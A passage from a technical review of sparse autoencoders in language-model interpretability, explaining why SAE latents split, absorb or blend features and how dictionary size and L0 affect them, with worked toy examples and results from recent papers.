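$$d_j\approx\sum_m g_{jm}\,e_m .$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $e_m$ is the direction of a meta-latent, and most of the weights $g_{jm}$ are zero. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and described each latent with about four of them on average.

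Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

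Leask and colleagues then tested whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents. They had GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation of each latent and meta-latent. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents that made up one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from a list of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, though, because the four wrong answers came from random latents. Knowing that a latent relates to science and Germany is enough to pick Einstein over four unrelated subjects, even if the meta-latents leave out most of what is distinctive about him.

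The meta-SAE explained 55.5% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest might consist of further pieces that a larger meta-SAE would find, and it might also include something specific to Einstein that doesn't break down into smaller pieces.

A model may also use a feature as a single unit even when its direction can be rebuilt from others. Suppose the model has a separate feature for Einstein, and later layers respond to it as a whole. Bricken and colleagues expect features with similar effects on the model's output to have similar directions, so the Einstein feature might lie close to those for scientists and Germany. A meta-SAE could then describe its direction as a mixture of theirs, even though the model doesn't build it from them. The experiment shows that broader directions can partly rebuild the directions of many latents, but we can't tell from decoder directions alone whether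 the model's computations combine those parts.

The meta-latents aren't obviously the smallest units either. They closely resemble the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked only slightly less well. The analyst also chooses the granularity of a meta-SAE. With 2,304 meta-latents and four used for each of the 49,152 latents, the average meta-latent has to appear in about 85 latents. A meta-SAE with different settings would probably split the Einstein latent differently.

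### Training latents to resist decomposition

To make latents harder to break down, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large and penalised the SAE for every latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The SAEs trained with and without the penalty both had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64.

Some latents became more specific. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had one for "too" in the sense of "excessively" and another for "too" in the sense of "also". On average, the gains were modest. The tendency of latents to fire together fell by 7.5%, and a score for how well short explanations predict a latent's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE, and the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. The strongest penalty made latents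 fire together more often. Results on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, were in the same direction at one setting, but Levinson hadn't fully trained those SAEs.

These results show that an analyst can change the granularity of some latents without changing the dictionary size or L0. The new latents may still be divisible, though. The two senses of "too" may well be separate features, but the penalty would favour any latents that a small meta-SAE reconstructs poorly, whether or not the model uses them as units.

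### Do other models and settings give the same picture?

L0 stayed roughly the same as the dictionary grew in the GPT-2 experiments, so these experiments can't show what would happen if the SAE could use more latents at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think that the number of active latents matters. An SAE can pick out a concept with a single latent or with several that are active together. A TopK SAE can combine only as many latents as may be active at once, however large its dictionary is. A low L0 therefore leaves less room to describe a narrow concept by combining broad latents, which may partly explain why large dictionaries give such a concept its own latent.

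Splitting also looks less universal in newer work on larger models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studied two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match at every larger SAE size tested.

Splitting may also depend on the method. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters in two ways. One used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The other decomposed the model's weights instead of its activations, looking for components such that removing any combination of those an input doesn't need barely changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues expected this requirement to prevent splitting, and they found less of it than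 with transcoders. This suggests that some of the transcoders' splitting comes from the method rather than the model. Less splitting is a form of stability, but it doesn't show that the components are the model's own units.

Splitting is also weak evidence about whether a model has broad categories. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If a large SAE has latents for letters and digits in base64 but none for base64 as a whole, the model may still represent the broader category.

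## Why does the training objective split broad concepts into narrow ones?

An SAE's training loss doesn't depend on whether the latents match the model's own features. Narrow latents usually lower this loss when the dictionary has room for them, even if the model represents only the broad features.

### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction, all six directions are perpendicular and have length one, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE could describe all nine coloured shapes with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

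Both dictionaries can rebuild every activation perfectly, but they differ in L1 penalty, which is the total activity of the latents. With six latents, a blue square needs "blue" at strength 1 and "square" at strength 1. With nine, the "blue square" latent must also have a direction of length one, so it has to be active at strength $\sqrt2$ to produce the same sum:

$$1\cdot b+1\cdot s=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{b+s}{\sqrt2}.$$

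| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents active per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity (L1 penalty) | 2 | 1.41 |

The nine-latent dictionary gives sparser descriptions by either measure, even though the network in this example has no feature for blue squares as such. This is for the same reason that a straight line is shorter than a route with a corner. If every latent's direction has length one, the total activity needed to produce a vector is at least the vector's length, and equals it only if all the active latents point the same way. The sparsest description of any activation is therefore a single latent with the same direction as the activation.

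An SAE with only six latents can't give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so it does well to use one for each colour and each shape. A seventh latent could represent blue squares, which would lower their penalty from 2 to 1.41. An SAE with 15 latents would have room for the six broad latents and the nine narrow ones, but the broad ones would never be active on a coloured shape.

A spare latent could also represent a feature that the dictionary lacks. Suppose the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the missing feature is as strong as the colours. A latent for the missing feature lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time it fires, while a latent for blue squares lowers it by about 0.056. Blue squares would have to be about 16 times as common as the missing feature before a latent for them reduced the total loss as much. This helps to explain why larger dictionaries both add new concepts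 and split old ones, since a latent for a common combination can lower the total loss more than a latent for a rare feature.

### Are the combinations mistakes?

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested a smaller version of the example, with two features of one kind and two of another. These form four combinations, so an SAE needs no more latents to represent the combinations than to represent the original features. When the two features in each input had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned combinations, and only one of the five learned any of the original features.

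A commenter on the post calculated the same penalties, 2 versus $\sqrt2$, but objected to calling this a failure. Because the strengths were equal, every activation lay on one of two diagonal lines, so the combinations were arguably the real features of the data. The post's author agreed.

A second version provides stronger evidence. The two strengths varied independently, so the activations filled a square evenly, with the original features parallel to its sides. Independent component analysis, the method used on brain scans, should recover those directions from the data, but the SAEs learned combinations almost every time. The L1 penalty favours latents along the diagonals because, if all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, their total activity averages 0.94, compared with 1 for latents parallel to the sides.

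### When a general latent falls silent

In the seven-latent dictionary, the "blue" latent fires on blue circles and blue triangles but not on blue squares, which have their own latent. An analyst who looked at a few examples would probably label the latent "blue" and miss the exception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

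In their main experiments, they asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations and looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so added a similar amount of the S direction.

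Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model used this information. Removing the "short" latent's contribution reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing that of any other latent. After they took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing what remained had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model still represented "starts with S" on this word, and that the gap was in the SAE's description.

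To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took the words that the probe classified correctly and counted those where every main latent for the letter was inactive while one other latent clearly carried the information. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. When kubadvorak replicated the measurement on one layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Chanin and colleagues think their measure misses many cases, because it ignores those where a main latent fires weakly or several other latents share the information. But kubadvorak notes that nearly all the evidence about absorption comes from this one spelling task.

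Ordinary feature splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, which an analyst can find and combine. With absorption, the analyst would need to find a separate latent for each exception.

L0 also affected which words each letter's latent fired on. At a low L0, the latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. They missed fewer at a high L0 but fired on more wrong words. The best balance between these errors differed from letter to letter.

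### Why silence lowers the penalty

Absorption follows from the same arithmetic as the coloured shapes example. Call "starts with S" the parent and "short" the child, because the child never occurs without the parent. Let their directions $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors. When both features are present at strength 1, using a separate latent for each gives a sparsity penalty of 2.

Now move a share $\delta$ of the parent's direction into the child latent, so that it points along $v+\delta u$. The parent latent then needs only a strength of $1-\delta$, and the total activity is

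$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This penalty falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, where the parent latent is inactive. The penalty on inputs with the parent alone stays at 1. Reconstruction remains perfect because the child never occurs without the parent, so the child latent never adds the S direction to an input that lacks it. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result in which the child latent's direction can grow longer than one, which reduces the penalty further.

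They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not fire on inputs that contained the child. The effect was weaker when the hierarchy was inexact. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired on inputs with both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

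BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they also showed absorption on artificial data. Only a few latents may be active, so when the parent latent is inactive, another latent can take its place and improve reconstruction. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute both splitting and absorption to training that optimises each input separately. In the example, the loss rewards describing each blue square and each blue circle with few active latents, but it does not reward using the same "blue" latent for both.

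### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends this argument to any pair of latents. Dorrell works out when a small change to the dictionary would lower the loss, and from this derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet. The derivation assumes nothing about how the data arose, unlike the theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary.

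For two latents $d$ and $e$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, $z_e$ the activity of $e$ on one input, and $\bar z_e$ its average over all inputs. If each latent is sometimes silent, the condition can be written as

$$\min_{z_d=0}\frac{z_e}{\bar z_e}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta\;\le\;\max_{z_d=0}\frac{z_e}{\bar z_e}.$$

The minimum and maximum are taken only over inputs where $d$ is off, so $e$ must still vary enough on those inputs. Dorrell's full condition compares each latent with all the others at once.

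Suppose $d$ means "dog" and $e$ means "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, so the two latents must point in exactly the same direction. If they don't, moving a little of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent reduces total activity, initially by $1-\cos\theta$ per unit moved, so the dictionary isn't optimal.

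Splitting and absorption both remove the conflict. The SAE can split "dog" into a latent for each breed, or keep a "dog" latent that fires only on dogs without a latent of their own (absorption). Either way, no two of these latents fire together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, the theory predicts that the "dog" latent will include some of the labrador direction, which is an example of feature hedging.

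"Blue" and "square" meet the condition, because each is often active without the other. Combinations such as "blue square" replace them only when the dictionary has room. But a parent and child concept are unstable at any dictionary size if the parent fires whenever the child does. This makes it hard to find "animal" and "dog" side by side in an ordinary SAE, which is one motive for hierarchical SAEs.

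### A test on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2. Among 3,700 latents that were active often enough, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on web text like that used in training. Random sets of up to 100 latents showed no violations either.

A pair can pass the test with a single input on which "labrador" fires strongly without "dog", even if the two fire together on all other labradors. But the penalty can still distort a pair that passes, as in the toy SAE with 5% exceptions, which showed partial absorption.

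The condition failed on other data, which shows that the test can detect violations. Dorrell found no pairwise violations on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent responded to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it fired very widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired, so the two became parent and child. Applying the same SAE to other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, with more of them the further the layer was from layer 8.

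The set of latents thus depends on which categories contain one another in the training text. If two categories overlap only partly in English but one contains the other in French, an SAE trained on French text might divide them differently from one trained on English text, even if both were trained on the same model.

### When does splitting stop?

With enough latents, splitting can continue until each data point has its own latent. If two latents with different directions are active on one input, a new latent pointing at that input can produce the same reconstruction with less total activation. Dorrell shows that when there are enough latents for this, a dictionary with one per data point is among the best possible solutions.

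Some data need far fewer latents. Activations that differ only in strength lie on one ray from the SAE's constant term and can share a latent. If blue squares differ from one another only in strength, and the same is true within each of the other combinations, nine latents are enough however large the dictionary is. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four were ever active, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a single line needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions.

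The penalty also sets a stopping point. Dorrell writes the penalty as $2\lambda$ times the total activity. Suppose the SAE leaves a residual of length $r$ on some input, and a new latent points straight along it. If the new latent is active at strength $f$, the loss on that input falls by

$$\underbrace{2fr-f^2}_{\text{error removed}}-\underbrace{2\lambda f}_{\text{penalty added}}=2f(r-\lambda)-f^2 .$$

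This can be positive only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$. Once every residual is at or below $\lambda$, no new latent in any direction can lower the loss.

Training penalises activity, so each active latent is weaker by $\lambda$ than perfect reconstruction would require. In the coloured shapes example with six latents, the reconstruction of a blue square therefore falls short by $\lambda$ in both the "blue" and "square" directions. This leaves a residual of $1.41\lambda$, which is large enough that a new latent would help. With nine latents, the residual is exactly $\lambda$, and splitting stops.

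This rule allows less grouping than it may seem to. An active latent already leaves a residual of $\lambda$ along its own direction, so if it points even slightly away from the activation, the total residual exceeds $\lambda$. With a larger $\lambda$, the SAE can ignore more of the activations close to its constant term, but one latent still can't permanently cover several distinct directions. In practice, researchers train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more with far fewer latents, so the SAE usually runs out of latents before splitting is complete, and the dictionary size determines where splitting stops.

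### Features with more than one dimension

So far, each feature has had a single direction. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle, seem to need a plane or a larger space. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that there is a particular reason why SAEs split these concepts.

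If activations of equal length are spread around a circle and only one latent may be active at a time, each latent covers a small arc. Keeping the error below 10% of the activation's length takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. The number of latents rises much faster in higher dimensions, growing at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ for a feature with $m$ dimensions, activation length $t$ and permitted error $\varepsilon$. On an ordinary sphere, where $m = 3$, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many latents.

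If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing up, down, left and right are enough to represent the whole circle, because any point is a weighted sum of two neighbouring latents. But their total activity averages 1.27 times the activation's length, while a single latent pointing straight at the activation needs only 1 times that length. The L1 penalty is therefore lower with many narrow latents than with four broad ones, for the same reason that it is lower with one "blue square" latent than with separate "blue" and "square" latents.

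Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the small set of perpendicular latents isn't optimal if the dictionary has a spare latent and $\lambda$ is small enough. They estimate that training would eventually use a number of latents proportional to $(t/\lambda)^{m-1}$, enough to place one within an angle of about $\lambda/t$ of every activation. By Dorrell's stricter rule, more latents would still lower the loss slightly, so the estimate is better read as the point where the gains become small. Dalili and Mahdavi also placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained five kinds of SAE with 256 latents. The SAEs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents with very similar directions.

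Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found manifolds, here meaning smooth curves or surfaces along which a concept varies, for temperature, colour, age, dates and other concepts. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses positions along the curve and not only separate points on it.

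Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types, with two dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, and found that reconstructing the curves well took many more latents than the curves have dimensions, even though a few latents firing together could in principle describe each curve. Most latents responded to one stretch of a curve, and these stretches overlapped. In the case of calendar years, some latents marked the decade, while others fired on years with the same final digit.

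In a test on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, sparsity (L0) affected how the SAE represented each manifold. When very few latents could be active, unrelated groups of latents each covered fragments of a manifold. Small groups covered whole manifolds best when about four latents could be active. When many could be active, the SAE spread each manifold over redundant latents. Changing L0 may therefore change whether a continuous concept is split at all, as well as the number of pieces.

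The boundaries between latents can also be arbitrary. If 32 latents divide an evenly filled circle, rotating them all by a few degrees gives an equally good set, so the boundaries come from the method even if the circle is part of the model. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this arbitrariness could explain some of the differences between SAEs trained with different seeds.

Continuous concepts could also use up latents that might otherwise represent new subjects. Dalili and Mahdavi describe a 2025 scaling analysis by Michaud and colleagues, in which an SAE may use so many latents on one manifold that it learns far fewer distinct features than expected for its size. A much larger dictionary could then cover only a few more of the model's concepts.

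### What the encoder can pick out

Dorrell's theory describes an ideal dictionary in which every input gets the best possible set of activities. A real SAE computes those activities with its encoder, which limits the categories available to it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) studies how these limits determine which concepts each type of SAE can extract.

In an SAE with an L1 penalty, each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and fires if the result is above a threshold. It therefore fires on every activation on one side of a flat boundary. An SAE with this kind of encoder can have a separate latent for each of the nine coloured shapes. For example, the "blue square" latent can add the amounts of "blue" and "square" and subtract those of the other colours and shapes, which gives a positive result only for blue squares.

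A single latent of this kind cannot isolate certain other categories. Suppose the activations for cold, mild and hot weather lie in that order on a straight line. One flat boundary can separate the cold end or the hot end, but not the middle. If the activations lie on an arch instead, with mild weather at the top, a flat boundary can separate mild from the other two. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that one latent can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains it, doesn't overlap the convex hull of everything else.

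Several latents together can pick out concepts that a single latent can't. For example, "mild" could be where a "not cold" latent and a "not hot" latent are both active. Even this fails if other data lie in the middle of the concept. If labradors sit at the centre of the dog activations, no group of latents firing together can pick out all the other dogs and leave the labradors out, however large the dictionary is.

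In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires depends on how its activation compares with those of the other latents, so the region where it fires can be split into several separate pieces. Bhalla and colleagues mapped the latents for days of the week and found that the TopK SAE's latents divided the space mostly by angle, while the latents of an SAE with an L1 penalty had straight boundaries.

The type of SAE can also affect how often general latents fail to activate. Dalili and Mahdavi trained five standard types on the same GPT-2 activations and measured absorption with the first-letter task. Average absorption ranged from 11% for TopK to 55% for JumpReLU. These types differ in their sparsity rules as well as their encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. But it does show that changing the type of SAE can produce quite different exceptions to "starts with S", even if the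 analyst keeps the dictionary size the same.

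## Do too few latents give broad features or wrong ones?

Splitting and absorption occur when a dictionary has spare latents, so an analyst who wants broad categories might train a smaller one. Ideally, its latents would be coarse but correct, as "dog" is for a labrador, but they could instead blend parts of several features and match none of them. In experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, such blends are common when features are correlated and the SAE has too few latents or can activate too few at once.

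### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, began with the smallest possible case, an SAE with a single latent and data with two features. The features have perpendicular directions and always appear at strength 1, and the first is present in a quarter of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent the first feature and ignore the second. Whether this happened depended on how often the two occurred together:

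| Relationship | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | When the first is absent | What the latent represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | the first feature only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | the first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | the first plus some of the second, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | the first minus some of the second |

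Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases, so the shortage of latents had caused the mixing. In the hierarchical case, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

Hedging lowers the squared error. Suppose the first feature is "dog" and the second is "labrador", 30% of inputs contain some other dog, and 10% contain a labrador, which activates both features. If the latent has a direction $d$ of length one and is active at the best possible strength, the error on input $x$ is $\|x\|^2-(d\cdot x)^2$. This gives:

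| Latent's direction | Error on other dogs | Error on labradors | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| "dog" plus 0.3 of "labrador" | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent reconstructs other dogs slightly worse than the pure one does, and labradors much better. Tilting the latent by a small $\varepsilon$ towards "labrador" reduces the error on labradors by about $2\varepsilon$ but adds only about $\varepsilon^2$ on other dogs, so some tilt always lowers the total. When Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these frequencies, adding an L1 penalty didn't move the minimum, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

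The "dog" latent in this example still detects dogs correctly, firing on all dogs and nothing else, but its direction is wrong because it adds a little "labrador" to every dog it reconstructs. That direction is close to the average of all the dog activations, so the latent resembles the centre of a k-means cluster. One could reasonably call it a coarse unit, even though its direction doesn't match the network's "dog" feature.

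Features that are positively correlated but not hierarchical cause a bigger problem, because the latent can also respond to the second feature when the first is absent. Nearly every feature in a language model is probably correlated with many others, so a latent might contain small parts of many features. Together, these parts could activate the latent when its main feature is absent.

Absorption tends to get worse as the dictionary grows, while hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error, gets worse as it shrinks. An analyst therefore can't avoid both problems just by changing the dictionary size.

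### Measuring hedging in a language model

Without a list of true features, researchers can only measure hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues therefore made two copies of a trained SAE, added 64 new latents to one copy, and trained both on the same 250 million further tokens. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between latent $i$'s decoder directions in the two copies, the hedging degree is

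$$h=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\|-\|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects $\delta_i$ onto the span of the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the span of 64 random directions. A positive value means the old latents changed more along the new directions than along random ones.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It was much greater in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but did not reach zero even in the largest. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had a much smaller effect, although hedging increased in BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was very low.

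In one case, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control how a web page looks. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" latent had apparently contained some of the CSS feature, much as the "dog" latent contained some of "labrador".

Hedging fell as width increased, which is good evidence that the latents in a small dictionary depend on which other features are missing. It never reached zero, but that is weaker evidence because random directions are a lenient comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so old and new latents may both move along the high-variance directions even without hedging. The measure also can't distinguish a meaningless blend from a useful broad latent that became narrower. For example,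 the "rel" latent had a sensible label all along.

### A large enough dictionary with too few active latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that similar mixing occurs when the dictionary is large enough but L0 is too low. They used five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Even this small reduction caused training to move the SAE's latents away from the correct directions.

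Four of the five features were independent of one another, and the fifth was correlated with all of them. The latents for those four each included some of the fifth feature when the correlation was positive, and a negative amount of it when the correlation was negative. Without correlation there was no mixing. Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most subjects rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the unrelated feature "Harry Potter".

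The main experiment used 50 features with a randomly generated pattern of correlations, of which 11 were present on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three levels of L0:

- At L0 = 5, every latent mixed several features, and those for the most common features were especially distorted.
- At L0 = 11, the SAE recovered all 50 features.
- At L0 = 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed features.

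They then built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at the same L0. The trained SAE therefore reconstructed the data much better, even though its dictionary was wrong.

The reason is much the same as in the labrador example, except that the missing latent exists but can't be active. Suppose feature $j$ is present at strength $m_j$ but its latent is silent because the limit has been reached, while latent $i$ is active at strength $m_i$. The correct dictionary leaves an error of $m_j^2$ from feature $j$. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ changes this to about

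$$m_j^2-2\varepsilon\,m_i m_j .$$

On other inputs, the tilt increases the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ lowers the total error. The correct dictionary therefore isn't even a local minimum, and training will move away from it regardless of initialization.

This theorem is less general than the experiments might suggest, because it assumes that the encoder and decoder share the same directions, that there are no constant terms, and that the same limit $K$ applies to every input. Its condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than $K$ features. If 11 is only the average number of features per input, the condition also holds at $K=11$, so the theorem doesn't show that the average is the right setting. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, whose BatchTopK SAEs can activate more latents on some inputs than on others.

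The theorem also predicts positive mixing for any two features that meet its condition, even if they are uncorrelated. The trained SAEs behaved differently, probably because of their constant term. This term can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so including that feature in a latent helps only if the feature is more common than usual when the latent fires. This fits the one-latent experiment with independent features, where the SAE's constant term included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, exactly its average.

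### What sparsity–reconstruction plots can hide

Researchers often compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lowest curve. On the data with 50 features, the hand-built correct SAE had a higher error than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. A researcher whose new training method found the true features could therefore plot the results in this range and conclude that the method was worse. A lower error at the same L0 is good evidence of a better dictionary only if L0 isn't too low.

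Correcting a low L0 late in training may not help. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but the SAE found the true features when they started at 20 and lowered it to 11. So it is safer to start with an L0 that is too high than one that is too low.

A related blog post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, states that "the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying distribution". In an experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, however, with only 25 latents for 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are present on average. The best L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size the analyst picks as well as on the data. Even at 7.6, the latents contained parts of the 25 features without latents of their own. This shortage of latents is probably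 closer to the situation in a language model, which likely has many more features than any SAE has latents.

### Larger artificial data sets

A model with 50 features is very small, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It has both hierarchies and correlations, and 34 features are present on average. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45, and tested how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. They scored this with F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects). A perfect score is 1.

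No SAE scored above about 0.88 at any L0. Linear classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information was available in the activations. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, as it did for the first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B. Most types of SAE did well at an L0 of around 25, below the true L0 of 34, as expected when the dictionary is too small to hold all the features.

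These results make it less likely that choosing L0 carefully would be enough. The best-scoring type, which uses nested dictionaries, reconstructed the activations poorly. The type that reconstructed them best, which picks its latents one after another, was poor at detecting features. When the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved, but its latents matched the features less well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more serious failure. The features in its artificial data were independent, so there were no correlations to exploit, and the SAEs' settings matched the data. Three of the four types of SAE still recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining 71% of the variance. Setting L0 correctly therefore doesn't guarantee correct latents, even when the data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis.

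### Estimating the right L0 for a real model

To apply their findings to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. In *Sparse but Wrong* they use the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, this is

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)| .$$

If two latents for perpendicular features also contain the same third feature, each with a cosine of 0.3 to it, their cosine with each other rises from 0 to 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average cosine between latents. On the data with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the features had only 40 dimensions to share and so had to overlap, which shows that the method doesn't depend on perfectly perpendicular features.

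They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. In both models, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best at this "elbow" when tested on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier has to recognise a property of a text using only a few latents.

If an L0 of about 200 is right, many public SAEs are too sparse. Most of those that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100. The GPT-2 SAEs in Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments had an L0 of 35 to 44 and might also be too sparse, although the right L0 for GPT-2 could be quite different.

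Newer releases use similar values. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 at four selected layers. Google's general recommendation in the model card for one of these sets, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, is an L0 of 30 to 60. This may be too low, but two other models are not enough to infer the right value for Gemma 3. Some of these SAEs also have up to a million latents, and the experiment with 25 latents suggests that a larger dictionary needs a higher L0.

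### How far to trust the estimate

The agreement between decoder similarity and probing is the strongest evidence that an L0 of 200 is meaningful, since they measure very different things. But probing is an imperfect check. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard tests for SAEs and found more random variation than researchers had assumed, even in the tests that held up best. Small differences in probing scores between neighbouring values of L0 may therefore mean little.

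The decoder measure is also much better at ruling out values of L0 than at choosing one. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point was somewhere in that range rather than at the elbow. Reading an elbow off a plot takes judgement, as it does in k-means, but this elbow is more informative because decoder similarity had a real minimum at the known correct L0 in the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to detect an L0 that is clearly too low.

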